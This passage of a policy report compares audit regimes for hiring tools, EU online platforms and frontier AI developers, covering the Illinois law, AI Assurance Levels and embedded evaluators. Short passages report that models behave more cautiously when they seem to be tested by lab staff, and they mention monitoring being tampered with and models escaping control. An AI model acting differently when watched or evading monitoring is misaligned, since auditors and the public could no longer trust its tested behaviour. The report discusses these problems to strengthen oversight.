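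More inspectors could quickly deal with missing dates and outdated audits. Checking whether an employer has wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply to it is harder, because an inspector has to learn how recruiters use the scores. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but WilmerHale describes a general power to issue subpoenas. The promised interviews and demonstrations would also help inspectors learn how the scores are used.

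An employer can follow every rule and still publish a pooled ratio based on the median score, so better enforcement won't improve the measurements. But the department defined the scoring rate and allowed pooling in its own rule, so it could probably change both without a new law from the council.

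## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes much further than New York's law, which requires an auditor to calculate a few ratios. Every year, the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an outside firm to judge whether they comply with the act, including its rules on the algorithms that recommend and remove content. By contrast, the AI Act will let most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Platforms have published two full rounds of DSA audits since late 2024 and part of a third. Most of the conclusions are favourable, but auditors have often declined to judge whether platforms comply with the most important duties.

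The audits apply to services with monthly users equal to at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. The European Commission designates these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They include Facebook, X, TikTok, Booking.com, Pornhub and Temu. In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. All three have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore be finished by the end of 2027, before Illinois begins requiring audits of frontier developers.

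### From risk assessment to published report

The yearly cycle has five steps:

1. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** The platform assesses the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It must also do an assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
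2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The platform takes measures to reduce the risks.
3. **Audit (Article 37).** An outside firm judges whether the platform met its duties under the act, including the first two steps.
4. **Response.** The platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.
5. **Publication.** Within three months of the audit, the platform publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its response. It may remove sensitive details from the public versions.

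Platforms publish their audit reports months after the audited period ends. X (2025), for example, published an audit in late November 2025 covering August 2024 to June 2025.

Each platform decides how to describe its own risks. Scott and Jahangir (2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*) found that Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. An auditor who checked only that X had listed the risk would miss its focus on images made elsewhere.

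### What the auditor must do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for DSA auditors. It requires "reasonable" assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence in the conclusion, so auditors need enough evidence to state whether the platform complied. Accountants also offer limited assurance, where they do less work and report only that they noticed nothing wrong.

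Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. For example, the act requires platforms to deal with users' complaints in a timely manner but doesn't define "timely". Facebook's benchmark is 72 hours, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), so the auditor can check a sample of complaints against that figure.

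The auditor must test the platform's internal controls for every duty and analyse other evidence of compliance. It must test the platform's algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts about compliance or thinks such tests are necessary. It might then run a recommendation algorithm in a simulated environment, collect data from the live site or try to get around the platform's safeguards. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff and test environments, and must not influence the choice of methods.

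For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive.** The platform complied.
- **Positive with comments.** The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements.
- **Negative.** The platform did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach any of these conclusions with reasonable assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations, so a platform subject to all of them could meet 177 and still receive a negative overall opinion.

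A platform with one failure can get the same overall label as a platform with fifty, because the regulation doesn't use the accountants' term "qualified" for an opinion that is favourable except for specific problems. KPMG classed 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative, a count that includes both qualified opinions and "adverse" ones, which are unfavourable as a whole.

The DSA also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the year after it. Its fee cannot depend on the result. Under the delegated regulation, these other services include consultancy, staff training and one-off tests of content moderation, but a firm that audits the platform's accounts is still eligible. No firm may audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten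 years in a row, so no platform will have to change auditors because of this limit until about 2033.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and also checks that the auditor is independent.

### What the audits have found

Three of the four largest accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

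In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026). In the second round, 19 of the 23 services audited received a negative overall opinion, and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions.

These second-round figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The results varied greatly from one duty to another:

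| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect children's privacy and safety | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Explain how recommendations work | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Tell people what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

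The good results on recommendations concern narrow duties, such as explaining clearly how the algorithm works. A platform can do that even if its algorithm shows harmful videos to teenagers. The first two rows cover that risk, and fewer than a third of the conclusions there were fully positive.

Across all duties, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while that of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which does some of these audits, describes this as steady improvement. Platforms probably did improve, since many had only just set up their procedures in the first year. But the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they can also improve when an auditor stops judging a duty the platform had failed.

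### Why auditors declined to conclude

Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence for the duties it did not judge. Auditors more often declined to judge a duty because of an open Commission investigation. In the first round, they gave no conclusion on how well AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had assessed and reduced systemic risks. EY declined to judge Facebook on 14 provisions in total.

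EY argued that the Commission might have important evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry group of large audit firms, had recommended this approach in many such cases. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel replies that the DSA doesn't explicitly let auditors skip duties that are under investigation. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY could not blame a lack of access. Holznagel's argument is stronger. The regulation lets an auditor withhold a conclusion when it lacks assurance, but someone else may always have more evidence, and the auditor's job is to judge the evidence it can collect. An investigation is also a sign that something may be wrong, which makes an outside check more useful.

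FTI audited X during a Commission investigation and still reached negative conclusions on its risk assessment and mitigation. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X also left borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people, and it treated this policy only as a safeguard even though the policy could also create risks.

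X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert acknowledges that the DSA doesn't require platforms to keep their auditors, and that other EU audit rules force companies to change auditors. But limiting how long an auditor can serve a client doesn't protect the auditor from being dropped after one critical report.

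Auditors also disagreed about how open investigations should affect the overall opinion. In the second round, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, according to KPMG, even though none of its individual conclusions was negative. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. BDO's decision seems to conflict with the regulation, which allows a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative.

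### Criticisms of the audits

Holznagel's main objection is that platforms set the standard for their own audits. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's audit report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that its interpretation was inadequate. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block.

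The auditors can reply that the regulation tells them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this instruction covers only how to measure compliance, not what the law means. The regulation's preamble gives the auditors some support, because it allows a "positive with comments" conclusion when a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark. An auditor may therefore pass a platform even if they think its benchmark is too lax. The arrangement has at least made the benchmarks public, so anyone can now dispute them, for example by arguing that seven violations is too many.

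The audits are weakest on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may be biased or not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. This is a strange reason to avoid a conclusion, since an auditor's tests could reveal those faults. EY did inspect the code and documentation of YouTube's recommendation system, but the check it reported only compared the system's main factors with YouTube's public description.

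The regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only when they have reasonable doubts, and this is their best defence. Holznagel thinks research, press reports and whistleblowers had already given them plenty of reasons for doubt.

Facebook and Instagram must offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that this setting did not stay on after users chose it. EY's first audits didn't mention the problem, which more testing might have caught. A Dutch court later ordered Meta to change its interface in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

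The dominance of large accounting firms may explain some of this caution. Albert argues that they brought habits from financial auditing and mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. These firms can staff a review of 178 obligations, and the regulation lets them bring in specialists on algorithms or fundamental rights. But the regulation requires them to judge whether a platform identified its risks correctly and whether its safeguards work, which they cannot establish from paperwork alone. KPMG attributes part of the difficulty to the law's broad wording and calls for more guidance.

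Redactions are a smaller problem because they affect only the public version, and the Commission can still read the full report. But even the unredacted parts often describe the auditor's methods and evidence too vaguely for an outsider to judge the work.

### Whether the Commission uses the audits

The Commission expected audits to "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision", but it has given little public sign of using them. It may be using them privately, since it keeps most of its evidence confidential.

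The European Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor library of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. According to Fabbri, the evidence came from X's answers to the Commission's questions, outside studies, interviews with experts and the Commission's own tests. One study found that the library contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) discusses the independent audit in response to an argument X made in defence of the library, but the Commission still found a breach. X is challenging the fine in court with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

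The Commission has since begun to judge the risk assessments themselves. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million, partly because the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service. The European Commission (2026) called the failure to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement". Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, although most other platforms had.

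The Commission has also been stricter than one auditor. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service to receive a fully positive opinion in the second round. Within months, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three similar sites had broken the DSA, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026). The Commission criticised the sites' risk assessments and faulted them for only asking visitors whether they were adults. Stripchat's auditor may have applied an older standard, because the Commission's guidelines on protecting children appeared only in July 2025. FTI, by contrast, has failed Pornhub on protecting children two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

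On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists public evidence, Meta's answers and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators as sources, but no audits. EY had audited Meta during that period with access to its staff and systems. In the first round of audits, EY declined to judge whether Meta had met its duties to assess and reduce these risks because the Commission was investigating them.

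## Illinois and the auditing of frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models take the most computing power to train. The audits begin in 2028. As with the EU's platform audits, each company hires an outside auditor to judge whether it obeys the law. The auditor must also judge whether the company follows its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe.

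### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) imposes the audit on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The calculations include later fine-tuning and the revenue includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company can qualify.

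From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year. On the same January date, developers must start publishing and following a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

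- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models the company uses only internally. It must also explain which capabilities the company considers dangerous enough to act on, but the company sets those thresholds itself.

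The act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and a ban on misleading statements about risk. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Law firms disagree about this scope. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reads the act this way, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe an audit of compliance with the whole act.

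In its framework, a developer might promise to have biologists test each new model before release, and to add stronger safeguards if the model's help with making a pathogen exceeds a set threshold. The auditor would check whether the biologists did the tests, whether someone with authority reviewed the results, and whether any required safeguards were in place at release. If the threshold is too high, the developer could release a dangerous model and still pass the audit.

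The ban on misleading statements brings the auditor closer to judging safety. If the developer has told the public that its model would be little help to someone making a pathogen, the auditor needs some view of whether that claim is reasonable. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that made an honest mistake could still pass the audit.

### Who audits, and who sees the report

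The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although nobody has settled what these are for frontier AI. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or approve a developer's choice of auditor.

The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU's limits on auditors selling related services to a platform they audit or auditing it for many years in a row.

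The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model. An auditor who insisted on both could probably get them, since it would be hard to assess a company's controls without speaking to the people who run them, but an auditor who didn't insist could complete the audit without either.

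The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest.

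Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some full reports, because the act exempts any that they hold from freedom of information requests. Developers must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. The lack of an explicit right is still a serious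 weakness, because officials cannot easily tell whether a redaction was justified without seeing the removed text. The European Commission can read the full audit of a platform, and Illinois could have given its attorney general the same right.

Only the attorney general can enforce the audit and framework duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be liable for skipping the audit or for breaking its own framework, so an audit that finds a breach could lead to a penalty. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in it.

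### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published six months before Illinois passed its law, proposes a more ambitious audit. An outside auditor would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards include regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies, so the auditor could criticise a framework that was too lax. The audit would also cover harms that the Illinois law does not, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

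The paper wants auditors to examine the whole company because a good result for one model can be misleading. It describes four ways this can happen:

- The company has a riskier model that the auditor didn't examine, perhaps one that only its own staff use.
- It changes the system after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries out a harmful task in many small steps as an agent.
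- The public product is secure but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are poorly protected. A thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

An auditor therefore has to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. A company that cannot account for its computing power may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about.

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor can find mistakes but takes much of what the company says on trust. An audit at the highest level is supposed to detect deliberate deception.

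| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inside of models, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
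| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. The cost figures are loose estimates.

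The Illinois audit falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. As in AAL-2, the auditor assesses the company's controls, reads unredacted documents and can demand other necessary material. But Illinois does not guarantee three other parts of AAL-2: interviews across the company, partial access to the inside of models, and repeating some of the company's tests. An auditor who only read documents would provide no more confidence than AAL-1 and would know less about the models, since even an AAL-1 auditor tests one. The audit could reach AAL-2, at least on the narrower question of compliance, if the auditor insisted on interviews and test logs.

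Illinois's requirements fall far short of AAL-3, in which the auditor monitors the company continuously and someone other than the company pays. Even an AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the maximum penalty for a first failure to have one, though a company that skipped it would also face bad publicity and higher penalties later.

### What outside testers do now

Developers already let some outsiders test their models, mostly by choice, and may describe the results in a system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* reviewed the practice as of December 2025 and found the reporting sparse and inconsistent. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them, and many omitted details of the methods. Contracts were usually confidential, so readers couldn't tell how much a company had influenced the timing, scope or publication of a test.

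Most testers could only send a model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few had more access. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Deeper access has sometimes included a model's written reasoning or internal documents. But tests were usually one-off, and companies often updated their systems without having them tested again.

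METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also reviews companies' own risk assessments. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot risk report by the AI company Anthropic, which gave it internal documents and written answers and let it interview key employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has been more cautious about calling its work auditing, and wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

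METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had seen a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence so readers know which ones they must take on trust, a practice other testers could easily copy.

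A later case shows what an outsider can learn from the full documents. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but sounded more certain than the private report. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. An Illinois auditor could also compare the public and private versions, because the act gives auditors the unredacted documents.

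### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier AI company give a team of outside "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies followed.

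Amodei's argument is partly about the limits of documentation. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator could find what the company left out.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture and the non-profit SecureBio as evaluators. It adds that Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

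Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need more than documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He is right that staff can explain which documents matter and whether anyone follows them, and this is a gap in the Illinois act. But he exaggerates, because METR learned something important about Anthropic's research by comparing two versions of one document.

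Chiodo nevertheless opposes embedding auditors with employees. He thinks they would go to staff drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is already too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

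Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. But those supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, which weakens the comparison. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A law that guaranteed access would answer this objection. It would not stop evaluators from becoming friends with company staff, though companies could rotate evaluators or use several unconnected teams.

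METR's criticism of Anthropic's "factor of 2" claim is some evidence that METR can still be independent. But one report is weak evidence, and capture would probably take longer to develop than the few weeks METR had spent inside the company.

Money is the other threat to independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason not to alarm them.

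Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor, but it is unclear whether investments on this scale would count as a forbidden financial interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. It also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### Redactions, expertise and models that notice the tester

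Anthropic reserves the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from its evaluators' findings. Amodei says the company cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to depend more on politics and commerce than on technical questions.

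Chiodo goes too far, because a full report on a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. Evaluators can be targets too: METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Who should decide what to remove from a report is a harder question. In both Illinois and Anthropic's arrangement, the company decides, at least at first. A regulator who could read the full report would be a better judge of whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

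There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, a standard that six METR employees could hardly meet.

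The Illinois audit requires less, because an auditor doesn't need a specialist in every part of training to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor could hire specialists from other organisations, which Illinois allows. More money is also available. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but training enough auditors will take time.

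Another difficulty is that models may behave differently depending on who they think is using them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the models tended to be more cautious and to reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to be an AI lab employee, though the average effects were small. The behaviour is harder to notice in newer models, which don't mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older models sometimes did.

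An auditor who tests a model under their own name might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it shows no sign of having detected a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary conversations does not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors can use deliberate tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared, and real conversations to check whether those tests were realistic. Steinhardt acknowledges that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

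An Illinois auditor can avoid some of this by checking procedures instead of testing models. But if the company's own tests produced misleadingly good results, the auditor could confirm that the company had followed every procedure and the public would still misjudge the risk. Tests can also mislead when models don't recognise testers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

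### Who would audit under the federal proposals

Members of Congress and AI companies have made several rival proposals for federal rules, none of which is law. They give different answers to the question of who would examine developers:

- Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, developers would hire private "independent verification organizations" that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper.
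- Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, each developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) envisages federal licences for evaluators.
- A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would use evaluators without requiring a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).
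- The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has since included both auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law.

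*Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors under public oversight because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. That is a good reason to use private firms for much of the work. But the developer would not choose or pay a government evaluator, and could not turn one away if the law guaranteed access, so government evaluators would address Gyges's main objection better than METR or Accenture can. Licensing private firms would be a weaker remedy, though it would let the government remove a careless auditor.

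A federal law could also change or end the Illinois audit requirement. The Illinois act lets developers follow designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could override the state's requirement without meeting that condition. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic's leaked bill would have displaced so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

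## Who may audit: auditor registers, ISO standards and accreditation

In most places, anyone can sell an AI audit. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires auditors to be impartial but sets no qualifications for them, and Illinois will not license or approve the firms that audit frontier developers. Buyers may struggle to tell a careful auditor from a bad one, such as the one that audited a New York hiring tool using randomly generated scores. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, robust rules of professional conduct and enough resources (BSA, 2025).

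Opponents of mandatory audits can point to the lack of rules for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists several state bills that would have required outside audits of AI systems, none of which had become law with that requirement intact. The state's frontier AI act lost its yearly audit before it passed, and so did an act on companion chatbots. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of rules on who may audit, which standards they must apply and how to hold them accountable. Its evidence was a letter from four business groups, which is weak support because they wrote it to oppose AB 1405, a bill that would create some of those rules.

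### California's register

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (final text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill and a companion bill, SB 813, on September 9, 2026.

A covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. An auditor would have to register before checking the supermarket chain's procedures for complying with California's rules on automated decisions. The same auditor could calculate impact ratios for New York City's law without registering, because it isn't a California law. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably falls outside the definition too, since the test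 measures the model's abilities rather than the company's compliance with a law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore goes too far in saying that the act stops unregistered people from conducting any AI audit.

An earlier version of the bill covered only audits required by state statute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. California requires hardly any, so the register would have covered very few audits. The final wording includes voluntary audits. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an outsider who audits a developer's controls for following its framework would probably have to register. That might include METR, depending on how its work inside Anthropic develops.

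To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits against, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are reliable. The act sets no exam or minimum experience, so a weak firm can register as easily as a good one. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, though customers will be able to compare auditors' procedures.

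The rules on how registered auditors behave are stricter:

- An auditor cannot have a financial or other interest that would impair its independence, though it can accept reasonable payment from the company it audits.
- It cannot audit a system or control that it designed, built or ran for the company.
- It cannot assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company during the previous 12 months.
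- Its staff cannot seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
- The audit team must have the necessary expertise between them.

An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final act has no such ban, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company soon afterwards.

The audit report must describe its limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. But the auditor gives the report only to the company, and the act doesn't require either of them to publish it or file it with the state. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Few outsiders will have seen enough to complain, so enforcement will depend largely on the auditor's employees,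 whom the act protects from retaliation if they report misconduct.

Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the act's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. Relying on the profession's standards makes sense for conflicts of interest, which accountants have long had rules for, but less sense for expertise. The act expressly tells other auditors to find any specialists the audit needs, while an accounting firm can rely on its profession's general duty of competence. Albert criticized accounting firms for mostly checking procedures and paperwork in the EU's platform audits.

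### Designated verifiers in California and Virginia

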